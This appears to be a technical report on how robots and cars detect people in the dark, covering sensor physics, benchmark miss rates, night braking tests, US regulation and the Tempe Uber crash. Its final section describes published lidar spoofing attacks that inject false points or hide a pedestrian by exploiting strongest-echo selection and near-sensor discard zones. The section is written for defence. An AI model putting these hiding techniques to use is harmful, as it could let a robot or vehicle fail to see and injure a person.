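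Headlights can hide a person from a camera. Each pixel holds a limited number of electrons. If the limit is 10,000 and the exposure gives a dark coat 10, anything more than 1,000 times as bright as the coat comes out plain white. A shorter exposure keeps detail in the bright areas but leaves the coat with fewer than 10 electrons. The range of brightness that a camera can record in one picture is its *dynamic range*, and higher gain narrows it because bright areas reach their limit sooner. Some headlight also scatters inside the lens and spreads over the picture. Suppose the coat and the wall behind it differ by 2 electrons. If the scattered light adds 1,000 electrons to every pixel, the difference stays the same, but the noise in it rises from 6 electrons to 45.

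Most current detectors are neural networks that learn from labelled photographs. *Automatic Labelling for Low-Light Pedestrian Detection* (2025) notes that most available photographs were taken in daytime. In the dark, these networks receive images that are lower in quality and unlike their training data.

Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026), in *Making the Discrete Continuous*, measured the effect on a detector that works with a camera's raw data. On real test images, its performance looked about the same at every light level. But the test set contained few really dark examples. Of 9,650 people in the images, fewer than 100 had an average below 100 electrons per pixel. Pais and colleagues therefore took 500 well-lit people and darkened the raw images in steps, with noise to match what the camera would have recorded. Between 1,000 and 10 electrons per pixel, the detector's score fell from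 30% to 10% or less. Below 3.5 electrons it found nobody. (The score, mean average precision, combines missed people, false alarms and how tightly the detector's boxes fit, so 30% does not mean that it found 30% of the people.)

The gain stayed fixed in that experiment, so the images became darker as well as noisier. A real camera would usually brighten them, so part of the fall in performance may come from the unfamiliar brightness. When Pais and colleagues matched the gain in a separate comparison, the detector scored about the same by most measures on artificially darkened people as on people photographed in low light. The experiment gives developers good reason to distrust an average test score, because anyone who looked only at the real images would have concluded that darkness made no difference.

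### Lidar and time-of-flight cameras

*Lidar* sends out pulses of laser light, usually near-infrared, and times their reflections. Light travels 1 m and back in about 6.7 nanoseconds, so the delay gives the distance. A *time-of-flight camera* lights the whole scene at once and measures the delay at each pixel. Darkness doesn't impair either sensor and may even help, because less other light masks the reflections.

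The safety laser scanners around factory robots sweep a beam through a flat plane. If anything is inside a preset protective field, the machine stops, whether or not the object is a person. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) sets requirements for these scanners and for time-of-flight cameras used in the same way. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2025) excludes complex classification of the detected object from its scope.

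A laser scanner's ability to detect a person depends on how much of its light the person's clothes reflect. Hochleitner (2019), in *safeHDDM*, a white paper from a scanner manufacturer, writes that a scanner must reliably detect a surface that returns only 1.8% of the light, such as the cloth of black trousers. The same figure appears in Keyence's *Specs Safety Laser Scanner SZ series*, for objects moving at up to 1.6 m/s. Acktar's *Safety Scanner calibration*, a page about black test targets, lists a range of 1.6% to 2.0% from an older version of the standard. These values apply at the laser's wavelength, so how dark a fabric looks is only a rough guide to how much laser light it reflects.

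IEC based the limit on clothing, not on a physical minimum, and cautions that scanners may miss objects with lower reflectivity. They can also miss mirror-like surfaces, which reflect the beam away from the scanner.

For an object wider than the beam, the echo is proportional to the reflectance and falls with the square of the distance, so the maximum range is proportional to the square root of the reflectance. SICK's *Operating instructions S3000 Safety Laser scanner* (2025) gives a typical warning range of about 20 m for objects that reflect 20%. By the square-root rule, the scanner would detect a 1.8% target at up to 6 m, which is close to the 7 m limit of the longest-range sensor head. A scanner may therefore detect a grey box across the hall but miss a person in black at the same distance.

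Research lidars don't necessarily meet the 1.8% requirement. In *Using 3-D LiDAR Data for Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Arora, Subramanian and colleagues (2024) mounted a 3D lidar at the base of an industrial arm and recorded 17 people doing assembly tasks around it. Black was the most common clothing colour, and cotton the most common fabric. Very dark clothes left holes in the lidar images, even when the person was close to the robot. In one recording, a person wore a reflective vest over black cotton, and only the vest returned any points.

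A missing echo is ambiguous, because a pulse sent into open space doesn't come back either. Software that treats a missing echo as empty space would fail to detect the person's arms and legs. If someone in a black sleeve reached towards the robot, the software would measure the distance to the vest, and the error could be most of an arm's length. Where the lidar did return points, it measured distance well, with a typical error of 6 cm against a motion-capture system, but that figure excludes parts of the body that returned no points.

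Arora and colleagues recommend reflective vests and helmets, but a narrow strip of reflective material can fall between two laser beams. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) calculated that the lidar it tested was certain to hit a 5 cm vest strip only up to about 3.6 m away, and in tests the detection rate fell beyond that distance. Legs can also fall between beams, since beams half a degree apart are separated by about 6 cm at 7 m. For its coarser 70 mm setting, SICK requires the scanner to scan at least 300 mm above the floor, because at ankle height the beams may pass on either side of a leg.

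A *retroreflector* sends light straight back to its source, so it returns far more light to the scanner than white plaster does. SICK warns that retroreflectors less than 1 m from the edge of the protective field can dazzle the scanner, and adds 200 mm to the required distance if they cannot be avoided. The warning concerns reflectors mounted nearby, but reflective vests use the same kind of material.

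Sunlight and dust mostly cause unnecessary stops in safety scanners. When other light drowns out the echo of a scanner's pulse, the scanner signals an emergency stop, according to Hochleitner. A scanner sensitive enough to detect black cloth also detects dust. The white paper promotes a newer design that sends about 80,000 pulses per scan, compared with about 500 in older scanners. It randomizes the timing of the pulses and adds up the matching echoes, which filters out most stray light and most pulses from other scanners. This raises the ambient light it can tolerate to 40,000 lux, less than half of full summer sun. Hochleitner advises against relying on these scanners alone in very dusty places such as sawmills.

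A scanner can also ignore anything that does not show up in several consecutive scans, which helps against drifting dust but slows its response. The reaction time of Keyence's scanner rises from 60 ms with two scans to 480 ms with sixteen, which would lengthen the separation distance in the earlier example by 1.1 m.

Lidar, like a camera, needs a learned detector to tell a person from a pallet. Arora and colleagues trained one on images made from the lidar's output. The version that combined three types of image performed slightly better in the main test but poorly after the floor layout changed, even though the person was wearing a reflective vest. So although darkness doesn't impair the lidar itself, the detection software can still fail in unfamiliar surroundings.

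### Thermal imagers

Everything at ordinary temperatures gives off infrared radiation, and warmer surfaces give off more. A thermal imager measures this radiation, typically at wavelengths of 7.5 to 14 micrometres, so it needs no visible light. *Thermal Imaging for Contactless Cardiorespiratory and Sudomotor Response Monitoring* (2026) reports that human skin has an emissivity of about 0.98, where 1 is a perfect emitter.

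The total radiation from skin or a wall grows with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. Skin at 34 °C gives off about 21% more than a wall at 20 °C, but only 2.6% more than a wall at 32 °C. A wall at 34 °C gives off as much as the skin, and against a warmer wall the person appears as a dark figure. In both cases, a rule that detects people as bright, warm shapes misses the person.

*Addressing environmental and atmospheric challenges for capturing high-precision thermal infrared data* (2018) analysed thermal drone recordings in which software detected only 7 of 25 people on one evening flight. Across the flights, the causes of missed detections included hot rocks, vegetation, and people being cooler than the hottest 1% of their surroundings. People look small from a drone, so this detection rate does not apply to a robot cell, but sun-warmed concrete or a row of hot machines could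 hide someone in the same way.

A learned detector can use shape as well as brightness, but it still needs some contrast. In a coastal scene from *WiSARD* (2023), a dataset for wilderness search and rescue, a detector using only thermal images missed people on rocks, while a detector using ordinary images found them with high confidence. In another scene, the thermal detector found a partly hidden person whom the other missed. *Multispectral State-Space Feature Fusion* (2025) reports that its detector, which uses both kinds of image, still has trouble with distant people whose heat matches the background and sometimes mistakes objects with similar heat for people.

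Thermal imagers measure the temperature of a person's outer surface, including clothing. The outside of a thick insulating coat settles close to the temperature of the surrounding air, so someone in winter clothing may show up mainly as a face, and may barely show up at all with a hood and scarf. In a cold store, insulating clothing can therefore reduce the strong contrast that a warm body would otherwise have against the cold background.

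According to the Snell Group's *IR Imager Limitations*, glass is opaque at wavelengths above about 5 micrometres, which include the range that most thermal imagers use. A person who is plainly visible through a glass door therefore does not appear in the thermal image until the door opens. Glass also produces sharp thermal reflections, so a warm figure in the pane may be the reflection of someone on the imager's side.

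### Radar and ultrasound

Radar sends out radio waves and works equally well by day and night. Many short-range units sweep their frequency upwards many times a second. An echo from farther away arrives later, when the transmitter has moved to a higher frequency, so the difference between the echo's frequency and the transmitter's gives the distance. Movement towards or away from the radar also shifts the echo's frequency (the *Doppler effect*). At 60 GHz, a person walking at 1.6 m/s causes a shift of about 640 Hz.

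Radar usually measures distance much better than direction. Its angular resolution in radians is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna array. With a 5 mm wavelength and an array 2 cm wide, two people 3 m away must stand about 0.75 m apart for the radar to separate them by direction alone. A wider array can separate people who stand closer together, but it costs more.

Walls, shelves and machines also return radar echoes, often much stronger than a person's. Radar software commonly removes echoes from everything that does not move. In outdoor tests, *A Hybrid mmWave and Camera System for Long-Range Depth Imaging* (2021) used the Doppler effect to find moving objects 300 m away whose echoes were about a hundred times weaker than those from their static surroundings. But a person standing still beside a steel cabinet produces almost no Doppler shift. If the chest moves 1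 cm over a three-second breath, the shift at 60 GHz is only about 1.3 Hz, so a filter that removes the cabinet's echo can easily remove the person's too.

Toha, Lu and Nirjon (2025), in *mmCounter*, used radar to record two people standing side by side, 15 cm apart, and then walking. While they stood, the radar detected no points from one of them. It detected far more points when they walked. This is a weakness for a safety rule, because a worker concentrating on a task near the robot may stand still for a long time.

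Better processing recovers much of the loss. In *Lightweight Range–Angle Imaging Based Algorithm for Quasi-Static Human Detection*, Trinh and Shaker (2026) mounted a low-cost 60 GHz radar on the wall of a furnished room and recorded three people standing, sitting and lying down. Two standard methods, which look for points stronger than their neighbours, detected them in 51% to 79% of frames on average, depending on the person and the method. In the worst case, the simpler of the two detected a person sitting on a sofa in 31% of frames. The new method, which looks for the largest connected patch among the strongest echoes, detected people in 92% to 95% of frames on average.

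These results come from rooms with a person in them, so they don't measure how often the new method would raise a false alarm. It could do so often, because it keeps roughly the strongest 1% of each frame even when the room is empty. Its speed is a clearer advantage. On a Raspberry Pi, a small cheap computer, it took 8 ms per frame, while the more accurate of the standard methods took 601 ms, long enough for a walking person to cover almost a metre.

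Toha and colleagues use radar to detect people by their breathing. Their system separates the small movements in the radar signal into sources, keeps those with the rhythm of breathing, and uses their positions to count the people present. In rooms it had been trained on, it scored 87% on a measure that combines missed and false detections, and its count was off by 0.6 people on average. In a new room, the score fell to 60% and the average error rose to 1.1 people. The method works best when people face the radar and needs many frames to pick out a breath, so it is better suited to checking that a room is empty before a robot starts than to stopping an arm in time. Echoes that bounce off several surfaces also cause problems in both settings, because they produce "ghost" points where nobody is standing.

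Ultrasonic sensors time echoes of sound too high for people to hear, so light doesn't affect them. Arora and colleagues list them among the sensors that researchers have considered for separation monitoring. Sound is slow, taking about 17 ms to reach a person 3 m away and return. The beam is usually wide, so a sensor may report that something is 2 m away without showing where in the beam it is. A large flat surface can return a much stronger echo than a person beside it, and soft clothing absorbs part of the sound. A single distance reading contains almost no information to distinguish a person from a box.

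The table compares the sensors when they work alone.

| Sensor | Effect of darkness | Other weak conditions | Can it tell a person from an object? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary camera | Severe: more noise, less contrast, longer exposures | Glare, backlighting, clothes that match the background | Yes, with a learned detector, but less reliably in the dark |
| Safety laser scanner | None | Surfaces below about 1.8% reflectance, mirrors, strong sunlight, dust, nearby retroreflectors | No, it reacts to any object in the field |
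| 3D lidar or time-of-flight camera | None | Dark clothes, strong sunlight, distance, limited resolution | Often, with a learned detector |
| Thermal imager | None, and contrast is often better at night | Backgrounds near skin temperature, glass, insulating clothes, warm objects | Often, from heat and shape together |
| Radar | None | Motionless people, people close together, large reflectors, ghost echoes | To some extent, from movement or breathing |
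| Ultrasound | None | Soft clothes, large flat surfaces nearby, wide beam | No |

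## How often people are missed in the dark

Most published measurements of missed detections at night come from road vehicles. Many new cars have *automatic emergency braking* for pedestrians, which uses cameras, radar or both to detect people, and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't react in time. Testers drive these cars at dummies in daylight and darkness, and insurers compare the crash records of cars with and without the system. Researchers who develop detectors usually score them on labelled images.

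### Miss rate and false positives per image

A detector's *miss rate* is the share of people in a set of images that it fails to find. Its *false positives per image* is the number of false alarms divided by the number of images. Suppose 1,000 images contain 500 people. A detector finds 450 of them and also marks a person in 100 places where there is nobody. Its miss rate is 10%, at 0.1 false positives per image.

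The detector gives every possible person a score, and the developer chooses the score above which it reports one. A lower threshold finds more people and raises more false alarms, so a miss rate means little without the false-alarm rate that goes with it. Pedestrian benchmarks therefore often average over a range of thresholds. The *log-average miss rate* is

$$\mathrm{LAMR} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{9}\sum_{i=1}^{9}\ln m(f_i)\right)$$

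where $m(f_i)$ is the miss rate at $f_i$ false positives per image, and the nine values of $f_i$ run from 0.01 to 1 in equal steps on a logarithmic scale.

Even the low end of that range allows too many false alarms for a robot. At 30 images a second, 0.01 false positives per image means a false alarm about every three seconds, and 0.1 means three per second. A robot that stopped for each one would get little done. Its developer can raise the detection threshold, which makes the robot miss more people, or have it wait for several detections in a row, which delays its response.

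Hwang, Park and colleagues (2015) published the KAIST dataset, which pairs visible and thermal images taken from a car by day and at night, so detection can be compared between the two. On the dataset's corrected labels, their baseline detector, which used both kinds of image, had a log-average miss rate of about 43% by day and 56% at night. MLPD, a neural network from 2021 that also uses both, reached 7.95% by day and 6.95% at night. A detector with thermal input therefore need not do worse after dark. The usual scoring leaves out people who are mostly hidden or less than 55 pixels tall, so the miss rates for everyone in the images would be higher.

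A miss in one image is harmless if the detector finds the person in the next, but misses, like large distance errors, tend to come in runs. If misses were independent, a detector with a 10% miss rate would miss someone in five images in a row only once in 100,000 attempts. Tests that cover a vehicle's whole approach to a person don't depend on misses being independent, because they count what happens by the time the vehicle reaches the person.

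### Braking tests after dark

For *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), the American motoring club AAA drove four cars from the 2024 and 2025 model years at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy crossing the road at walking pace. At night the cars used low beams on a road without street lighting. Each car made five runs per condition, first with the dummy in ordinary clothes and then in the high-visibility shirt and trousers that road workers wear.

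| Car | Ordinary clothes, day: avoided | Ordinary clothes, night: no response / braked but hit / avoided | High-visibility clothes, night: no response / braked but hit / avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 5 of 5 | 2 / 1 / 2 | 5 / 0 / 0 |
| Toyota Camry | 5 of 5 | 0 / 0 / 5 | 0 / 0 / 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 5 of 5 | 1 / 3 / 1 | 0 / 2 / 3 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 3 of 5 | 0 / 1 / 4 | 0 / 0 / 5 |
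| **Total** | **18 of 20** | **3 / 5 / 12** | **5 / 2 / 13** |

In 2019, AAA ran the same night test on older versions of the same four models. None gave a warning or braked in any of 16 runs, so avoiding 12 of 20 collisions is a large improvement.

The car failed to respond at all in only three of the eight night collisions with the dummy in ordinary clothes. In the other five, it responded too late. In daylight, the Accord warned at an average of 18 m from the dummy; at night, in the runs where it warned at all, the average was 9.5 m. The Malibu's warning distance fell from 18.5 m to 10.8 m. The Camry and the Model 3 warned at about the same distance by night as by day. A car braking at 1 g needs about 6.3 m to stop from 40 km/h. In one run, the Accord began to brake 5.9 m from the dummy and hit it at 17.5 km/h.

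A car can detect a pedestrian and still hit them. In daylight, the Model 3 warned of the dummy in ordinary clothes in all five runs but never applied its emergency brakes. It hit the dummy in two runs, at about 26 km/h, and in the other three it slowed enough to avoid a collision when the driver released the accelerator. The warnings show that the car had detected the dummy, so the fault lay in a later step.

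A quarter of the high-visibility night runs got no response, and all of those misses were the Accord's. The average is therefore of little use to someone buying either a Camry or an Accord.

Five runs are also very few, since five successes out of five are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level. Showing a failure rate below one in a thousand at the same confidence level takes about 3,000 independent runs without a failure.

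The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, varied the street lighting as well as the clothing in its tests for *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). It drove three 2023 vehicle models at 25 mph (40 km/h) towards a crossing dummy, with no street lighting and with 10 and 20 lux on the crosswalk. *Lux* measures the light falling on a surface. US federal guidance recommends 20 lux for crosswalks; offices commonly have about 500. The table gives the average speed reduction with low beams, where 100% is a full stop.

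| Car and clothing | No street lighting | 10 lux | 20 lux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V, black clothes | 0% | 9% | 39% |
| Honda CR-V, white clothes | 0% | 95% | 62% |
| Honda CR-V, reflective jacket | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V, reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5, black clothes | 30% | 31% | 84% |
| Mazda CX-5, white clothes | 38% | 33% | 32% |
| Mazda CX-5, reflective jacket | 53% | 58% | 62% |
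| Mazda CX-5, reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 0% |

More light usually helped when the dummy wore black, but when it wore white, the CR-V slowed less at 20 lux than at 10. A developer who tested only at the lowest and highest light levels could therefore miss poor performance in between.

The reflective strips ran along the dummy's limbs and joints, a pattern that helps human drivers recognize a walking person. Neither car slowed for the dummy wearing them at any light level. IIHS does not know why, though Kidd, the study's author, thinks the moving strips probably confounded the sensors. The third car, a Subaru Forester, stopped in every trial but one, and in that one it slowed by more than 80%. So the strips do not make every system fail, and manufacturers can fix the fault.

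Sensor type only partly explains how well cars perform in the dark. In earlier trials, IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) compared eight small SUVs in full darkness on a covered track. The only car with radar alone, a Volkswagen Taos, performed about the same in the dark as in daylight, but its daylight result was the worst of the eight. The two best at night combined a camera with radar, but three others with the same combination did no better than the two camera-only cars, one of which was an older Forester. Good headlights did not reliably help either. The two worst performers on low beams both had headlights that IIHS rated good.

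IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022) reported the institute's first night ratings. Of 23 vehicles, 4 earned the top rating and more than half earned the lowest rating or no credit.

### What the crash records show

Test-track dummies cross at a set speed and angle, unlike real pedestrians, so Jessica Cicchino of IIHS studied nearly 1,500 police-recorded crashes involving cars from the 2017 to 2020 model years. *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems on Pedestrian Crash Risk* compared pedestrian crashes per insured vehicle-year between cars with and without automatic braking, in models where it was optional. It also compared pedestrian crashes with a type of crash that the braking system cannot affect, to correct for how much and how riskily people drive.

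Cars with the system had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes overall. Cicchino also knew the lighting conditions for nearly 650 of the crashes. The system cut the odds of a pedestrian crash by 32% in daylight and by 33% under artificial light at dawn, dusk or night. IIHS reports that it made no difference on unlit roads at night.

That is stronger evidence than a track test provides that darkness matters in practice, but it cannot show how much of the loss came from missed detections. The system also made no difference on roads with limits of 50 mph or more, and many unlit roads are fast. At higher speed, a car that detects a person at the same distance has less time to stop. The sample could also be too small to reveal a small benefit, and the cars are now six to nine years old.

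More than a third of fatal pedestrian crashes in the US happen at night on unlit roads, according to IIHS's *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark* (2022). IIHS cited that figure when it asked the federal regulator to require pedestrian automatic emergency braking that works in those conditions.

### The US standard for night braking

The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), issued such a requirement in May 2024. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127 applies to new cars and light trucks. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), a vehicle must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness and brake automatically for them at up to 45 mph. The night tests are run in at most 0.2 lux of ambient light, with low beams and again with high beams, and the car must not touch the dummy. In AAA's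 tests at 25 mph, only the Camry stopped in time in every night run with the dummy in ordinary clothes.

When NHTSA announced the rule, it called the technology "mature enough to require" in all new cars and light trucks. In November 2024 it corrected an error in one pedestrian test and clarified the requirements for warnings, but rejected the other changes petitioners had requested (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). The main carmakers' association challenged the rule in court in January 2025. The court paused the case the next month while the government reviewed the rule.

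On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that in the agency's preliminary tests of 2025 models, systems struggled at high speeds and in low light. Safety advocates call the delay unnecessary. The 2029 date stands until NHTSA adopts the proposal, although several headlines describe the extension as done. The proposal would also set out how to verify that a system can detect its own malfunction and alert the driver, according to FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*.

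The delay also reflects concerns other than whether cars can find people in the dark. According to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, carmakers object most loudly to another part of the rule, which requires a car to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph. NHTSA's notice, quoted in Land Line's *NHTSA*, cites "uncertainty in whether the fleet can comply" and engineering decisions that manufacturers must make years ahead. Still, NHTSA named low light among the weak points two and a half years after it had called the technology mature.

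### The Tesla inquiry

NHTSA is also investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving, driver-assistance software that steers, accelerates and brakes under the driver's supervision. It opened the inquiry in October 2024, after four reported crashes in reduced visibility, including one in which the car killed a pedestrian. At the time, the inquiry covered about 2.4 million vehicles. It was still open in May 2026, when TimesLIVE's *Tesla Model Y first vehicle to pass new US driver-assistance tests* (2026) described the concern as a possible failure to detect poor visibility or warn drivers about it.

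Those crashes happened in sun glare, fog and airborne dust, so the inquiry is only partly about darkness. It matters to robots because it concerns whether a system detects that its own view has become unreliable. The same month, the 2026 Model Y became the first car to pass NHTSA's new driver-assistance tests, which include emergency braking for pedestrians. That result is compatible with the inquiry's concern, because a car can stop for a dummy in prescribed conditions and still keep driving when glare blinds its cameras.

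### The Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car controlled by Uber's self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She seemed to step out of the dark in dashcam footage, and many people thought the car's sensors had failed to detect her at night. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs what the sensors had registered.

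| Seconds before impact | State of the software |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects her; the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar detects her; the class is "other", and the software predicts that she will not move |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The class changes several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The class becomes "bicycle" |
| 1.2 | The software predicts a bicycle in the car's path and starts a one-second hold on its response |
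| 0.2 | The hold ends; the car begins to slow down and sounds an alarm |

The car was travelling at about 44 mph, or 20 m/s, so the radar first registered her about 110 m away. At a deceleration of 7 m/s², the car would have needed about 28 m to stop. Full braking could have started as late as 1.4 seconds before impact and still prevented the collision, but the car hit her at 39 mph.

Darkness contributed little to the software's failure, because radar and lidar both detected her in time. The trouble began when the software kept changing how it classified her. After each change, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it treated a woman walking steadily across the road as something that had just appeared. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and it never classified her as a pedestrian.

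Uber's design choices also contributed to the crash. Its engineers had added the one-second hold to keep the car from braking hard for false alarms. They had also set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off while their own software was driving. They relied on a human operator to step in, but the operator was looking at a phone. Darkness may have made Herzberg harder for a person to see, but the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

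A rule like the one in Safe Hands could fail in the same way. If the presence signal turns true only when the software classifies an object as a person with high confidence, a person whose classification keeps changing never triggers it, even if the sensors measure their position accurately. The laser scanners around factory robots avoid this problem because they stop the machine for any object in the protective field.

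### Whether detectors miss some people more often

If detectors miss some groups of people more often than others, an average miss rate understates the danger to those groups. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, divided pedestrians in US dashcam images into lighter-skinned and darker-skinned groups and ran standard detectors on both. The detectors scored about five percentage points lower on the darker-skinned group. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for time of day, so night images alone don't explain it. They tested research models, not the software in any car on sale.

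Li, Chen and colleagues ran eight pedestrian detectors on four road datasets, and the results changed between versions of their paper. The 2023 version reported a gap of 7.52 percentage points between lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people, which widened in images with low brightness and contrast. The main findings of the later version, *Bias Behind the Wheel*, are that the detectors missed children about 20 percentage points more often than adults and performed differently for men and women at night.

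The evidence on skin tone is mixed, but the gap for children is large and appears in both versions. Part of that gap probably comes from size, because a child covers fewer pixels than an adult at the same distance. Skin tone is hard to study in these images because a distant pedestrian in a coat shows little skin, and annotators often cannot judge its tone, especially in the dark. Only 3,513 people in Li and colleagues' datasets had a skin-tone label, compared with 20,115 who had an age label.

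Skin could make up far more of the evidence that a person is present for a robot at close range than it does on the road, because a bare hand or forearm may be the only part of the person in a wrist camera's view. A home robot may also work near children, whom a factory can exclude, so its miss rate should not be taken from tests with adult dummies.

### What carries over to robots indoors

A car at 40 km/h has to detect a person 10 to 20 m away, while the robot in the earlier separation example needed only 1.2 m. A person at 1.5 m covers about a hundred times as much of the image as at 15 m. The Accord's range fell from 18 m to 9.5 m at night, but a loss like that would hardly matter to a slow robot arm. Late detection is mostly a problem for fast vehicles, although a mobile robot at full speed in a long aisle is closer to the car's situation.

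The outright misses are more worrying. The Accord did not respond to the dummy in high-visibility clothing even from a few metres away. If the detector didn't recognize the pattern of reflective strips as a person, getting closer may not help. Warehouse staff often wear the same kind of clothing. Because the strips reflect light back towards its source, the effect may be weaker for a camera with no lamp beside it, but perhaps not for lidar or a time-of-flight camera, which emit their own light.

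Road tests also do not cover some difficulties of detecting people at close range. A robot's camera may capture only a torso without the head, or one hand. Workers kneel, bend over a box or stand still for minutes, but the dummies in these tests were upright and walking. Cars also have headlights, while most indoor robots depend on the building's lighting.

Road systems also miss people partly because their makers want few false alarms. Unneeded braking is dangerous in traffic. Land Line reports that NHTSA has been investigating some Freightliner trucks since 2023, after 18 complaints of automatic braking with no obstacle, which in some cases stopped the truck in its lane. A slow robot that stops for nothing usually loses only a few seconds, so its developer can set a lower detection threshold than a carmaker and miss fewer people with the same sensor.

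Comparable measurements for indoor robots are scarce. Tests of mobile robots, arms and humanoids seldom state how much light fell on the person, let alone give a miss rate at several light levels. The simulated noise in Bajrami and colleagues' tests, for instance, represents small errors in distance, not a camera's failure to detect a person in the dark. Manufacturers' limits on ambient light cannot replace these measurements. The 40,000 lux that Hochleitner gives for a safety laser scanner is a maximum, whereas an ordinary camera needs a minimum, which developers using one in a safety function usually have to find by experiment.

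The gap matters because robots will often work in light too dim for people. A warehouse that runs on robots can switch off its lights at night to save power, and a technician or guard may then walk in with a torch. In a power cut, a battery-powered robot keeps moving while emergency lighting may provide only about 1 lux on the escape route. That is a twentieth of the light on the crosswalk where the CR-V slowed by only 39% before it reached a dummy in black.

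A test that filled the gap would measure the light at the person's position, not at the ceiling, and repeat the approaches at several light levels, down to the darkest in which the robot may operate. It would include dark and reflective clothing, crouching and motionless people, and bodies only partly in view. It would also report missed approaches separately from missed images, along with false stops per hour. To show a miss rate below one in a thousand, the developer would need 3,000 runs for each combination of light and clothing that the claim covers.

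## How outsiders deceive sensors

Miss rates and error bounds describe accidental errors. An attacker can choose when and where an error occurs and how large it is, so an error bound of 0.10 m, measured under normal conditions, does not limit how far off a spoofed reading can be. Some attackers forge messages after the sensor has taken its reading. Others deceive the sensor itself, by sending it false light, sound or radio waves or by changing the scene in front of it, and the sensor processes the false signal as it would a real one.

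### False objects and hidden people

A lidar calculates distance from the delay of an echo, but a basic receiver can't distinguish its own laser's pulses from others of the same wavelength. If a pulse from another source arrives 20 nanoseconds after the lidar fires, the lidar reports a point 3 m away, whatever is really there.

An attacker can use such pulses to inject a false object into the sensor data. For a rule about people, this causes only a false alarm, although staff who have to keep restarting the robot may be tempted to switch the rule off. Removing a real person from the data is far more dangerous because it causes a missed detection.

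Attackers have quickly become better at injecting false points into lidar data. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) reports that the number they could place at a chosen distance rose from about 10 in 2017 to more than 6,000 in the paper's own tests, which is enough to draw the outline of a car or a person.

Early attempts to hide real objects from lidar also had modest results. In 2017, researchers hid a metal plate about 40 cm across for less than four seconds. *You Can't See Me* (Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2022) then reported what seems to be the first attack to hide a person outdoors. The attack exploits two ordinary features of lidar systems. Many lidars keep only the strongest echo from each direction, and the lidar or its software discards points very close to the sensor, often within 0.4 to 1 m, because these tend to be unreliable. The false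 echoes were stronger than the real ones and seemed to come from inside the discarded zone. The lidar therefore kept them instead of the person's echoes, and the system then discarded them, leaving what looked like open space.

In the outdoor test, a pedestrian crossed 4 m in front of a stationary vehicle while the attacker's device was at the roadside, 8 m from the lidar. For about 17 seconds, the lidar recorded no points from the pedestrian, and the driving software detected nobody. In a separate measurement, the attack still removed points from 10 m away, but it removed fewer at greater distances and fewer by day than at night.

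Cao and colleagues also put the lidar on a small household robot that drove towards a person at 0.1 m/s. The attack removed at least 90% of the person's lidar points 95.9% of the time, and all of them 85.4% of the time. In a test with a car moving at about 5 km/h, they used a traffic cone instead of a person. They tested collisions with people only in simulation.

The attack could blank out up to 45° of the lidar's view. At distance $d$, an angle $\Delta\theta$ covers a width of

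$$w = 2d\,\sin(\Delta\theta/2)$$

At 1.21 m, the protective separation distance in the earlier example, a 45° angle spans 0.93 m, which is wide enough to hide a person from a robot until the robot can no longer stop in time.

A developer could treat very close echoes as a reason to stop instead of discarding them, but Cao and colleagues note that users usually cannot change the sensor's internal threshold. They also propose a check based on the horizontal direction of the points. On simulated and real recordings, it detected every attack and raised a false alarm in 0.02% of normal cases. The check should suit indoor robots, because walls return an echo from almost every direction, so an empty sector is suspicious. Black clothes can leave a similar gap, but a robot should slow down for that too.

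### Random timing and pulse fingerprints

To place a false point at a chosen distance, an attacker has to predict when the lidar will fire. If the prediction is off by $\Delta t$, the false point is off by $c\,\Delta t/2$, where $c$ is the speed of light, so an error of 100 nanoseconds moves it by 15 m. Many newer lidars make this harder by randomly varying the time between pulses, which manufacturers introduced to stop lidars from interfering with each other. Some lidars instead use a *pulse fingerprint*, sending pulses in pairs, varying the interval within each pair, and ignoring pairs with the wrong interval.

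Sato and colleagues tested nine commercial lidars, old and new. They measured injection on seven, and only one, an older model, let them draw a shape of their choice. They used their measurements to simulate attacks on several object detectors. Without random timing, a false car fooled the detectors at least 88% of the time. Random timing cut the rate to 34% or less for most detectors. A fingerprint as complex as the one they measured lowered the success rate by only 3% on average, because enough attack pulses matched its interval by chance. IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Tech Vulnerable to Attack, Study Finds* credits both features with deterring false objects, but random timing seems to account for most of the protection.

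Neither random timing nor fingerprints reliably prevented attackers from hiding a person from the lidar. A rapid stream of strong pulses drowns out the real echoes, and the lidar reports random distances in place of the person. Random timing doesn't prevent this because the attacker doesn't need to predict when the lidar will fire, though fingerprints were an obstacle at first.

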